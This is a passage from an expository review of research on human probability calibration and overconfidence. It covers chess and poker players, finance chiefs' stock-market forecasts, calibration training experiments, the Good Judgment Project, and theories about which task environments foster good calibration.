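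Heck and colleagues conclude that overconfidence can persist in conditions that ought to eliminate it. In APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, Heck suggests that it may be a universal part of human psychology. That is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of the top players, unless they are an exception. The same article describes a study by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning in which complete beginners were not overconfident, but became so after a little experience and remained so until their skill caught up. This early phase cannot fully explain the chess players' overconfidence, because most of them had been competing for far too long.

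### Whether the players could be right

Some of the players may have been better than their ratings showed, because a rating depends on past games and lags behind when a player improves. In *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, vladchess argues that the Elo system reacts too slowly for players who are improving fast.

Heck and colleagues tested this by looking up the players' later ratings. After a year, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the level they had claimed. If the claims had been fair estimates and the ratings had caught up, roughly half should have done so. The test is a little strict, because someone who claimed 150 extra points and gained 100 counts as a failure, and the rating of someone who rarely plays cannot catch up. But people who have competed for nearly two decades seldom improve quickly, so the lag probably explains only a small part of the 89 points.

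Ratings can also be wrong for a whole group of players. *Should These Quantities Be Linear* (2023) discusses an analysis by Jeff Sonas, who found that scores fell short of what the ratings predicted, mainly among players rated under 2000. In games from 2021 to 2023, the shortfall reached 15%. Weak players may therefore be closer in skill to strong ones than their ratings imply. But this cannot explain why players expected to beat their equals, because if everyone rated 1500 really plays like a 1600, two of them should still score 50% against each other.

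Another objection to many studies of self-assessment is that perfectly rational people can appear to overrate themselves. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025) describes this argument, made by the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra. Suppose 100 people take a test that the best 70 pass, and they learn only whether they passed. Anyone who passed has a 50 in 70 chance, or about 71%, of being in the top half, so 70 people can correctly say that they are probably better than average.

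The average belief in this example is still right, because 70 people at 71% and 30 at zero average out to about 50%. The chess players' average was wrong by 89 points, so the argument does not explain their error. The finding that weak players overestimated themselves most is less certain. Luck moves ratings up and down, so a group of low-rated players will include some who have recently been unlucky and are right to think they are better than their ratings.

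### Misjudging skill and misjudging events

Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish three things that people call overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking that one's performance is better than it is, overplacement is thinking that one ranks higher than others when one doesn't, and overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Moore and Healy think overprecision is the most persistent of the three. The chess survey measured overestimation, whereas most calibration studies are closer to measuring overprecision.

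Overestimating one's skill does lead to bad forecasts of one's own results. The Elo formula shows what happens to the forecasts of a player who adds 89 points to an accurate rating:

| Opponent's rating | Score the ratings predict | Score the player expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 points lower | 76% | 84% |
| Equal | 50% | 62.5% |
| 200 points higher | 24% | 35% |

The errors all go in the same direction. If these were probabilities of winning, the calibration curve would run below the diagonal along its whole length, as it did for some early rain forecasters. The errors would disappear if the same player forecast a game between two strangers.

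For this reason, the chess survey does not contradict Keren's finding that expert bridge players were well calibrated. Keren asked both the declarer and the defenders for the chance that a contract would succeed. Bridge players who overrated themselves would be too hopeful about a contract when playing it and too doubtful when defending against it, and these errors would partly cancel out in the pooled results. Keren's experts, however, showed no such bias towards their own side. The top-rated chess players were accurate too, so the two studies agree about the best players.

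Wanting a particular outcome can also distort forecasts of events that don't depend on the forecaster's skill. Simons cites a study of American football fans who remained overconfident about their favourite team even though they learned every week whether they had been right. Comparing chess players' forecasts of their own games with their forecasts of other people's would show how much of the problem comes from having a stake in the result.

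### Predicting one's place in a tournament

Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, surveyed players at two poker tournaments in a Californian casino, with 155 and 167 entrants, and a chess tournament in Sintra, Portugal, with 93. Before play began, players estimated what percentage of the field they would finish ahead of. A perfect estimate earned $10 or $20 at poker and €10 at chess, and an error of five percentage points or more earned nothing.

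| | First poker tournament | Second poker tournament | Chess tournament |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts analysed | 122 | 116 | 60 |
| Average overestimate, in percentage points | 10.0 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Variation in results that the forecasts explained | 0.1% | 0.7% | 39% |

The poker players' forecasts were no better than random guesses. Luck matters a lot early in a poker tournament, when a strong player with weak cards can easily be eliminated. Anyone who allowed for this would have given an answer fairly close to 50%, but in the first tournament about 35% of the players expected to finish in the top fifth. The players were too optimistic on average, and they also seem to have thought their finishing place was much more predictable than it was.

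The chess players' forecasts were informative, but the players did not use everything they knew when making them. The organisers had posted everyone's rating at the entrance. When Park and Santos-Pinto asked players what percentage of the field had a lower rating than their own, the answers correlated strongly with the true figures (0.87). These answers and the forecasts together predicted the results better than the forecasts alone. Like the bridge players whom Simons followed, the chess players had a good idea of how they ranked but still expected to do better.

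Higher-rated players made more accurate chess forecasts, but experience did not help. The typical error was 22 percentage points, and an extra 100 rating points went with an error about 3 percentage points smaller. Among players with the same rating, those who had entered more tournaments made slightly larger errors, if anything. Only 49 players gave the information needed for this comparison, so it is suggestive at most.

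Entrants in the second poker tournament could also choose between a certain $2 and various bets on their own performance. The riskiest bet paid $20 for finishing in the top 10%, and 34% of the players chose it. Park and Santos-Pinto treat the popularity of the risky bets as further evidence that players overestimated themselves, but a taste for gambling could also explain it. A player with no idea of their chances would assume a one in ten chance of winning the $20, which makes the bet worth $2 on average, the same as the certain payment. Six of the 48 players who chose this bet won it, so they averaged $2.50, more than the certain payment.

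Park and Santos-Pinto acknowledge that tournaments may also attract people who overrate themselves. Forecasting one's final place also differs considerably from Keren's task. Estimating the chance of winning each poker hand would be closer, because similar hands come up many times in an evening and the estimate would depend more on the cards than on the player's opinion of their own ability.

### Finance chiefs and the stock market

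Chief financial officers (CFOs) regularly have to estimate uncertain quantities when they help decide how much their companies borrow and invest. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, analysed 13,346 forecasts from a quarterly survey of US finance executives, most of them CFOs, between 2001 and 2011. The executives forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. They gave a low figure and a high figure, judging that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below the first and a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding the second.

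The actual return should have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time, but it did so only about 36% of the time. This is overconfidence about an event, because the executives had no influence over the outcome and were not judging themselves. Returns fell below the range about as often (30.5%) as above it (33.2%), so optimism alone does not explain the errors.

The executives' ranges were far too narrow. On average they ran from −2.7% to 11.8%, a width of 14.5 percentage points. The middle 80% of one-year returns between 1950 and 2011 ran from −13.4% to 28.8%, a width of 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range that wide. The historical figures were easy to find, so the executives could have done much better by starting from them.

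The evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, so the 13,346 forecasts cover only about ten years of market history, including the crash of 2008. None of the 280 CFOs surveyed in the first quarter of 2008 gave a range that contained the next year's return (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020, *The Persistence of Miscalibration*). But the crash cannot explain all of the miscalibration, because even in the calm period from June 2003 to November 2006, the ranges contained the return only 59% of the time. A separate study of Japanese chief executives, which Ben-David and colleagues cite, found almost the same overall figure of 36%.

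Poor arithmetic does not seem to be the cause either. In one survey, executives estimated without a calculator how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it every year, and 54% came within a year of the correct answer, 20. Those who were further off did not give noticeably narrower ranges for the stock market. Executives who gave narrow ranges for the market also tended to give narrow ones for their own companies' projects, which suggests a general habit rather than a mistaken view of the stock market.

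The Denver weather forecasters who chose their own temperature ranges did far better on a similar question. They saw a new outcome every day, whereas a finance chief waits a year to learn whether a forecast was right. The way companies select managers may also play a part. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory that overconfident managers take large risks and end up either at the top or out of a job. If so, companies promote some people partly because they were lucky and overconfident.

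### How finance chiefs respond to a miss

Boutros and colleagues extended the data to 2018 and followed executives who answered more than once. Across 14,800 forecasts, the ranges contained the actual return 31.5% of the time. Calibration did not improve over the years, and the figure was only 24% for forecasts made since late 2011.

The executives did respond to their mistakes. In 4,643 cases, the researchers could compare a range with the actual return and with the new range the same person gave a year later. After a miss, executives widened their range by an average of 2.0 percentage points, or about 16%. But the ranges that missed had averaged only 12.3 points wide, and the historical record suggests they should have been about 40. An executive who widened by 2 points after each miss would need about fourteen misses to reach that width.

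Executives also narrowed their ranges after a hit, by about 5.6 points. Someone with good 80% ranges hits four times as often as they miss, so to keep the width steady they must widen four times as much after a miss as they narrow after a hit. The executives instead narrowed more after a hit than they widened after a miss. If they kept making changes of this size, their ranges would settle at a width that contained the return only about 26% of the time. The researchers' other estimates of these changes imply up to 37%, and the actual figure, 31.5%, lies between the two. This arithmetic is rough because the ranges that hit were often unusually wide for the person who gave them, so some narrowing would have followed anyway.

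The executives who most needed to widen their ranges did so least after a miss. Those whose early ranges averaged less than 10 points widened them by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance, while those who started with ranges of more than 20 points widened them by 7.4 points. Practice in the survey did not help either. Executives widened their ranges by about 3 points after missing on their first response, but hardly at all by their ninth.

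Boutros and colleagues think the executives learned in a roughly rational way from a bad starting point. The ranges imply a belief that returns typically differ from the forecast by about 5.5 percentage points, when the historical figure is about 17. Suppose an executive holds this belief as firmly as if it rested on 25 years of data, and then sees a return 17 points away from the forecast. Averaging the squared deviations gives a new typical deviation of

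√((25 × 5.5² + 17²) / 26) ≈ 6.3

This would widen the range by about 15%, close to how much the executives widened theirs. The belief is now based on 26 years of data, so the next surprise will change it slightly less.

The theory explains why learning was slow and faded with experience, but not why anyone would hold such a belief so firmly when the historical record contradicts it. Forgetting may explain some of the slow learning more simply. An executive who cannot remember last year's range, or remembers it as wider than it was, will not know that the return fell outside it. Whatever the reason, even the executives with the longest records, four of whom had made more than 40 forecasts, did not become calibrated, according to the researchers quoted in Benefits Canada.

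## Whether training and experience carry over to unfamiliar questions

The finance chiefs forecast the same quantity year after year without becoming calibrated. Even people who are calibrated on their usual questions may not be calibrated on unfamiliar ones. Calibration transfers if a person who learned it on one kind of question also shows it on another. Researchers have tested for transfer by giving experts questions from outside their work, and by training people on one task and testing them on another.

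### Experts outside their usual work

Weather forecasters have long practice at stating probabilities, so they are a good group to check for a general skill. Keren's 1987 paper on bridge mentions a 1985 result that meteorologists were no better calibrated than students on general-knowledge questions. The St. Louis forecasters had similar trouble with a question much closer to their own work, when they had to forecast rain anywhere in the area instead of rain at one point.

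Keren's distinction between understanding a situation and putting a number on one's certainty makes the meteorologists' result more informative. Nobody would expect meteorologists to understand general-knowledge questions better than students do. But if years of forecasting had made them better at putting a number on any feeling of certainty, they should still have had some advantage. They had none, so this skill seems to have been specific to the weather.

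Training in probability theory doesn't seem to transfer either. Wagenaar and Keren (1985) compared dealers, statistical experts and lay people in *Calibration of probability assessments by professional blackjack dealers*, the blackjack study that Bolger described. The statisticians did no better than the lay people, although the odds in a card game follow from the theory they use at work. The 1976 review also found that knowledge of psychology did not improve the graduate students' calibration on psychology questions.

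These studies compared existing groups, so they have the same risk of selection effects as Keren's bridge study. Training experiments can avoid this risk by assigning people to training at random.

### Early training experiments

Adams and Adams showed in 1958 that people can learn to be better calibrated on a single task. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe the experiment in their 1976 review. In each session, participants classified 156 pairs of words as synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. Fourteen participants saw their calibration curves after each of five sessions, and by the last session the average gap between their confidence and accuracy had shrunk by 48%. Another six learned only how often they had used each confidence rating, and their gap grew by 36%.

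Adams and Adams described a test of transfer in 1961. Over four days, participants estimated the percentage of blue dots among red ones, judged whether general statements were true, and lifted weights while blindfolded. On the fifth day they judged 256 word pairs, a new task. Eight people who had received calibration feedback during the first four days were significantly better calibrated on the word pairs than eight who had received none.

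This is some of the best evidence for transfer, but it comes from only sixteen people. The training was also unusually varied, which may have encouraged participants to learn something that did not depend on the task.

### Eleven sessions of feedback

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, trained people much more intensively on one kind of question: general-knowledge items with two possible answers, according to Stone and Opel. Participants completed eleven sessions of 200 questions each. After each session, they received their calibration curve, their Brier score and a measure of their overconfidence, and discussed the results with a researcher for five to ten minutes.

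The participants' calibration improved considerably over eleven sessions, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. Before any training, about a third of the participants used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks.

The improvement from training carried over modestly to several related probability tasks and not at all to two others. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff could not explain why the training sometimes did not carry over, or why some people had not needed it.

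Sixteen people from the two experiments later took another test, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) describe in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* Six had finished eleven sessions about a year earlier, and the other ten had finished three sessions between three and six months earlier.

The researchers dropped one of the sixteen, who seemed to have misread some instructions. The 500 questions asked which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two events came first. The table compares the trained group with twelve untrained people and with the eight probability-judgment researchers mentioned earlier.

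| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered correctly | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Calibration index | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Answers that claimed certainty | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| How often those answers were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (1 is ideal) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

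The trained group had the best calibration index and claimed certainty less than half as often as the untrained group. This is good evidence that the effects of training can last for months, but weaker evidence that they carry over to unfamiliar questions, because the questions were much like those used in training.

The last row is more revealing. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff split the questions into an easier half and a harder half, using the size of the difference between the two populations, distances or dates. They then calculated

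Sensitivity = (confidence on easy questions − confidence on hard questions) / (accuracy on easy questions − accuracy on hard questions)

A person scores 1 if their confidence rises exactly as much as their accuracy. The trained group scored 0.30, so when their accuracy rose by 10 points, their confidence rose by only about 3. They were no better than the untrained group at telling which questions were hard.

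Training had instead lowered their confidence across the board. The researchers estimated that untrained people would be neither overconfident nor underconfident on a test where they got 78% of the answers right, and trained people on one where they got 63% right. Together with the sensitivity scores, these estimates imply roughly the following errors on other tests:

| Share of answers right | Untrained | Trained |
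| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 14 points overconfident | 6 points overconfident |
| 80% | 1 point underconfident | 12 points underconfident |

Training therefore improves calibration on hard questions and worsens it on easy ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff acknowledged that the trained group might have been lucky, since the test was about as difficult as the training questions. Whether training appears to transfer to an unfamiliar task could depend on the same coincidence.

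Clarke's 1960 experiment had already shown that good average calibration can hide this problem. After twelve practice tests in which they checked their own calibration, five listeners tried to identify words through noise and rated their confidence. They appeared well calibrated on average, but they tended to be overconfident about words that were hard to make out and underconfident about clear ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that training might not transfer unless trainers used hard and easy tasks separately.

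### Feedback on answers and feedback on calibration

Calibration feedback groups people's results by probability, which people given only outcome feedback have to do themselves. Stone and Opel also distinguish both kinds of feedback from teaching the subject itself, as in their art history lecture.

In 1962, Stuart Oskamp compared two kinds of training using 200 personality-test profiles of hospital patients. Twenty-eight psychology undergraduates judged whether each patient had been admitted for psychiatric or purely medical reasons. The students then judged the same profiles again, with half the students trained to be more accurate and half to be better calibrated.

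The accuracy group learned four simple rules for reading the profiles and, for part of the session, found out after every ten profiles which answers were right. The calibration group saw their calibration curves after every 50 profiles and discussed how to improve.

| | Accuracy training | Calibration training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of answers right | 67% → 73% | 68% → 68% |
| Average confidence | 78% → 78% | 78% → 74% |
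| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 17 → 10 points | 15 → 11 points |

Both groups became better calibrated, but for different reasons. The accuracy group's confidence did not change, and their accuracy rose towards it. They had learned about personality profiles, which would not help them with questions about anything else. The calibration group had learned to be less confident, which they could at least try on other subjects. Oskamp's experiment does not isolate the effect of learning the answers, because the accuracy group also learned the rules.

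Later research supports the view that calibration feedback mainly changes people's confidence. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal (1992) had people make 55 forecasts about football games in each of four sessions and gave different groups different kinds of feedback. Stone and Opel report that calibration feedback improved calibration, mostly by reducing overconfidence, but had no effect on discrimination. Feedback on discrimination improved neither discrimination nor calibration.

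A calibration curve can show a forecaster that their 90% predictions come true 70% of the time, but not which of those predictions will fail. To work that out, the forecaster has to know more about the football teams.

### The Good Judgment Project

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours or days. *Developing expert political judgment*, a paper on training for forecasting tournaments, criticises earlier research for using students who may have had little motivation and one-off tasks that cannot show whether an improvement lasts. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that included Tetlock and Mellers, avoided both problems and produced the strongest evidence that people can be calibrated on varied questions.

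The project took part in a tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions over three years. The questions included whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date and who would win Taiwan's presidential election. Volunteers could update their forecasts as often as they liked until a question closed.

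The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about fifteen, and to receive training or not. Those assigned to training received an hour of it before making any forecasts. The researchers advised them to consider how often similar events had happened, average different opinions and use statistical models where they could, and warned them about both overconfidence and excessive caution. The trainees also took a practice test in which they stated their confidence and then learned how accurate they had been.

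The project gave all forecasters Brier scores, updated them whenever a question closed, and ranked the forecasters on leaderboards. The researchers measured confidence as the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that forecaster thought most likely, and compared these probabilities with how often those outcomes occurred.

| | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
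| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Moore and colleagues report overall overconfidence of 3%, although the forecasters' average confidence (65.4%) exceeded their average accuracy (63.3%) by 2.1 points. Both figures are much smaller than the 9% average that the paper cites from a review of earlier studies. The data for the second and third years exclude the project's best performers, known as superforecasters, so a small elite did not produce the result.

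Training roughly halved the overconfidence of people working alone, and the effect did not fade during the year. About two-thirds of the reduction came from lower confidence and the rest from better accuracy. This is a form of transfer, since an hour of general advice and a practice test affected forecasts about world events many months later. But the researchers note that the regular scores may have helped the lessons last.

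### Large errors at the top of the scale

The forecasters' average calibration error was small, but their errors were much larger when they were most confident. Events they called certain happened only 84% of the time, and events they gave a 95% chance happened 90% of the time.

Claims of certainty made up 7.8% of the forecasts and were too high by an average of 16 points. They therefore added about 1.2 points (0.078 × 16) to the overall overconfidence, more than half of the 2.1-point total. The remaining forecasts were overconfident by only about 1 point on average.

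Extreme forecasts were least reliable soon after a question opened, when the forecasters had the least information. The forecasters were well calibrated over most of the scale, but their forecasts above 95% were generally no more accurate than those between 86% and 95%. Calibration worsened near 100% in all four groups, so training had not eliminated the problem.

### Varied topics, similar questions

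The project's questions covered many countries and subjects. Knowing about papal elections, for example, would not help anyone forecast a North Korean nuclear test. In that sense, the questions were much less closely related than bridge deals or daily rain forecasts.

IARPA's questions were similar in other ways. It chose events with clear outcomes, usually due within a year, and avoided those it thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. Most questions asked whether something would happen by a deadline. Forecasters can approach many such questions the same way, for example by starting with how often similar events happen and lowering the probability as the deadline approaches if the event hasn't happened. A forecaster could learn this from a question about one country and use it for another.

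The results near the deadlines fit this explanation. Confidence and accuracy rose together as a question's closing date approached, and Moore and colleagues point out that the passage of time is useful information. With two days left, a forecaster who has learned nothing new about the negotiations can still be more confident that a treaty will not be signed in time. Forecasters don't get this help on questions whose answers never become clearer with time.

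The forecasters also had some choice over which questions to answer. On average they answered 65 of the 344, and the scoring encouraged them to skip those on which they did not expect to beat the typical forecaster. If they could tell which questions suited them, the results may overstate how well they would have done on questions they had to answer. However, their ratings of their own expertise on each question had little relation to their accuracy or calibration, so they may not have chosen well.

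It is also unclear how much of their calibration the forecasters had learned. Untrained people working alone were only 4.3 points overconfident, and calibration was good from the start. Forecasters with three years' experience in the tournament were no better calibrated than those with one. If people had gradually learned calibration from their scores, the more experienced forecasters should have been better calibrated, although Moore and colleagues suggest that learning could have offset some fading of the training's effect.

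Short deadlines may explain part of the difference from Tetlock's earlier experts. Moore and colleagues report that those experts were more than 20% overconfident about long-term outcomes in their own fields, but only about 3% overconfident about short-term outcomes outside them. The 3% figure is close to that of the project's untrained forecasters. The experts had neither the project's training nor its regular scores, so they may have been less overconfident simply because the questions were short-term and unfamiliar.

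The volunteers were unusual too. Nearly two-thirds had a master's degree or a doctorate, and most spent several hours a week on their forecasts. Unlike people in most laboratory experiments, they could look things up. The project therefore shows that people can be calibrated across many topics when they have time, information and regular scores, but it did not test whether the same people would remain calibrated without these conditions.

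### What carries over

Giving less extreme probabilities is the habit most likely to transfer, because it requires no knowledge of the subject. People can learn it from a single round of feedback, which would explain why ten further sessions added so little in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiment. Friedman's two-minute warning to national security officials worked in much the same way, by leading them to give less extreme probabilities.

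But this habit helps on hard questions and hurts on easy ones. To know which kind they face, people need to tell when they are likely to be right, and there is little evidence that training on one subject improves this ability on another.

Checking how often similar events happen may also carry over to unfamiliar questions, since the project's training taught it and trained forecasters were slightly more accurate. The researchers did not test each piece of advice separately, so they could not say which part helped. Checking is hard when nobody has recorded how often similar claims turned out to be true.

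*Stay calibrated*, a guide from the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, is more optimistic. It compares calibration to physical fitness, which people build through habit, feedback and repetition. The comparison fits the evidence poorly, because most of the improvement in the longest training experiment came at once and years in the forecasting tournament added no measurable improvement. Kadane and Lichtenstein, by contrast, suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". The Good Judgment Project gives good reason to think this view is too pessimistic, at least for people who keep learning how their forecasts turn out.

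## Which features of a domain produce calibration

Calibration carries over only partly from one kind of question to another, so the conditions in which people learned to judge presumably matter a lot. The usual explanation for good calibration is fast, clear feedback, but the groups studied also differ in how similar their judgments are from case to case, whether they state probabilities as part of the job, whether they have a stake in the outcome, and whether anyone else checks their answers.

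### The groups compared

| Group and task | Calibration | Speed of feedback | Clear outcome | Outcomes seen | Similar judgments | Numbers part of job | Stake or influence | Outside review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather forecasters, rain | Good | Under two days | Yes | All | Yes | Yes | No influence | By the public |
| Expert bridge players | Good | Minutes | Yes | All | Yes | No | Both | No |
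| Amateur bridge players | Poor | Minutes | Yes | All | Yes | No | Both | No |
| Clinic doctors, pneumonia | Poor | Fast if X-rayed | If X-rayed | Some | Yes | No | Stake | Little |
| Intensive care doctors, survival | Fairly good | Days or weeks | Yes | All | Yes | No | Both | Little |
| Canadian intelligence analysts | Good but too cautious | Months | Usually | Most | Partly | Yes | Stake | Yes |
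| Security officials, survey | Poor | After the survey | Yes | None beforehand | No | Seldom | Neither | No |
| Finance chiefs, stock market | Poor | A year | Yes | All | Yes | Partly | No influence | No |
| Good Judgment Project volunteers | Good except near 100% | Weeks or months | Yes | All | Partly | Yes | Scores only | Public rankings |

The table's entries for expert and amateur bridge players differ only in calibration, so calibration must also depend on something the table omits, such as practice or talent.

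Most of the features also have exceptions in both directions:

| Feature | Well calibrated without it | Poorly calibrated with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast feedback | Canadian analysts | Amateur bridge players |
| All outcomes seen | Emergency doctors judging heart attacks | Finance chiefs |
| Similar judgments | Good Judgment Project volunteers | Finance chiefs |
| Stating numbers | Expert bridge players | Meteorology students |
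| No stake or influence | Expert bridge players | Finance chiefs |
| Outside review | Expert bridge players | US intelligence reports |

Seeing most of the outcomes comes closest to being necessary for good calibration. Every well-calibrated group in the first table sees most of them, except perhaps the emergency doctors, who probably hear about many of their patients. The Israeli students are a stronger counterexample, because they were well calibrated about Nixon's visits without any feedback.

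Clear outcomes are missing from the second table because researchers can measure calibration only on claims whose outcomes they can establish. They cannot tell how well calibrated people are on vague or unresolvable claims.

### Shanteau's task characteristics

The psychologist James Shanteau thought that the nature of the task determined how good experts could become. In his view, experts do well when the thing they judge stays the same, problems repeat, outcomes are fairly predictable and feedback is available. In *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992), he pointed out that decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive psychologists had concentrated on experts in static subjects such as physics. This would explain why the two fields had reached opposite conclusions about expertise.

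*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reproduces Shanteau's lists of professions. Livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants performed well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did some tasks well and others badly.

Comparing the groups gives this theory mixed support. Finance chiefs forecast a changing, unpredictable market and do badly, as the theory predicts. But weather forecasters and bridge players do well, even though the weather changes constantly and bridge players have to anticipate what other people will do. The Canadian analysts also did well, although their profession is on the list of poor performers. The theory works better for tasks than for whole professions. But it still doesn't explain why pediatricians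 with more training were better calibrated on X-rays but not on throat cultures, since both tasks repeat and have a definite result.

Shanteau was also writing about competence in general rather than calibration specifically. An expert can be very good at telling strong cases from weak ones and still state the wrong probabilities.

### Whether the task can be learned

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, restate Bolger and Wright's 1994 theory that good expert judgment requires two conditions. The task must be learnable, meaning that experts have good data, sound models or usable feedback. It must also have "ecological validity", meaning that the question falls within the expert's normal work and asks for the answer in a familiar form. Bolger and Wright had found six studies in which experts performed well and nine in which they performed poorly,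 and they thought these conditions explained the difference.

The form of the answer can affect calibration. Wright and colleagues describe an experiment in which students forecast events such as the pound falling below a dollar. Of the 36 students, 29 were better calibrated when they stated probabilities than when they stated odds.

The requirement that questions be familiar fits the St. Louis forecasters' trouble predicting rain anywhere in the area. It also fits the results of the security officials, who answered a rapid quiz unlike their normal work.

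Learnability explains calibration less well. Amateur bridge players are poorly calibrated even though their task is learnable and the questions are familiar. One possible explanation is that people must also pay attention to the feedback. In Wagenaar and Keren's blackjack study, dealers saw thousands of hands a week but were no better calibrated than lay people about how often certain hands occurred. Wagenaar and Keren thought the dealers had no motive to notice these frequencies. The same could be true of amateur bridge players, although a player who loses points on a failed contract has more reason to notice the outcome than a dealer does.

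The theory also risks becoming circular if researchers call a task unlearnable whenever experts do it badly. Wright and other colleagues asked life insurance underwriters and students to estimate how likely various dangers were to occur and to cause death. Both groups overestimated these likelihoods, and the underwriters' direct estimates were no better than the students', though the underwriters did better at some comparisons between dangers. The researchers concluded that underwriting was not truly learnable.

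In this case they had independent evidence. Firms assess junior underwriters by how closely they agree with senior ones, and may discover a mistake only when a customer dies twenty years into a policy. But a fair test of the theory would require rating the learnability of tasks before measuring the experts' performance.

When a task offers no feedback, Wright and colleagues recommend at least making sure the probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability, such as the rule that the chances of all the possible outcomes add up to 100%. But their evidence suggests that this does little to improve calibration. In one of their studies, people whose probabilities were more coherent were no better calibrated than others. In another, forecasts that the researchers calculated from people's simpler estimates were no better calibrated than forecasts people made directly.

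### Regular environments and practice

Kahneman, who had long studied errors of intuition, and the psychologist Gary Klein, who had studied its successes among firefighters and others, agreed that people develop skilled intuition under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and people must have prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. They give bridge and poker as examples of environments that are regular but still uncertain, because skill improves a player's choices without guaranteeing that each one succeeds. They think that the future price of a stock and long-range political events are almost completely unpredictable.

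Kahneman and Klein also explain that professionals become overconfident because they cannot feel the difference between an intuition that comes from skill and one that does not. People's confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together rather than on how good it is. Professionals who are skilled at one task may therefore be just as confident at another where they lack skill. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Professionals gain confidence from succeeding at short-term judgments, but the feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

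This account fits the finance chiefs and the poor long-range forecasts of Tetlock's experts. It also fits weather forecasters, who predict routine rain and temperature better than hail, according to Kahneman and Klein.

However, the theory is mainly about accuracy, and calibration does not require a predictable environment. A person who gives a coin toss a 50% chance of heads is calibrated despite being unable to predict the result. The finance chiefs could likewise have been better calibrated if they had given ranges as wide as the historical record suggested. The market's unpredictability explains why they could not distinguish good years from bad ones, but it does not explain their overconfidence.

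Larrick and Feiler claim in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. An unpredictable task does give poor feedback about which clues to trust, but people can still learn from it how often they are right, and calibration depends on knowing that.

The amateur bridge players seem to meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, unless they have practised too little. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters need 10,000 hours of practice, and add that talent matters. Too little practice may well explain the amateurs' poor calibration, but without a figure for how much practice calibration requires, the same explanation could be given for almost any badly calibrated group.

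### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between "kind" learning environments, where people learn the right lessons from experience, and "wicked" ones, where they learn the wrong ones. The standard example of a wicked environment is the practice of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were obvious. The physician felt patients' tongues and then predicted that they would develop the disease, and the predictions came true because the physician's hands were spreading it.

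Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, define the difference by comparing the cases people learn from with the cases they later judge. The environment is kind if the two sets match apart from random variation. It is wicked if they differ systematically, which can happen in several ways:

| Mismatch | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Some kinds of case are missing from experience | A manager never sees how rejected applicants would have performed |
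| The cases to be judged have narrowed | A local university lowers its standards, so the best applicants disappear |
| The judge's action changes the outcome | The people the manager hires get excellent mentors |
| Experience has no bearing on the new cases | A manager predicts performance from appearance |

This theory best describes the selective feedback in the pneumonia clinic. The pediatricians who predicted X-ray results were in a kinder environment because they judged only patients who were X-rayed. The theory also explains why calibration may not transfer to unfamiliar questions, which by definition do not match past experience.

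One practical consequence is that more experience may not help when the mismatch is systematic.

The theory is less helpful in explaining why some people, such as bridge amateurs and finance chiefs, fail in kind environments. Hogarth and colleagues attribute errors in these environments to the person, for example to poor ways of combining information, but this doesn't explain why experts avoid the errors and amateurs do not. When Hogarth and Soyer let participants watch a simulated random process play out many times, the participants' judgments became quite accurate on problems that people usually get wrong. Kind environments may therefore improve judgment more when people see many outcomes together than when the outcomes arrive one at a time over several years.

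### Neglect of base rates and predictability

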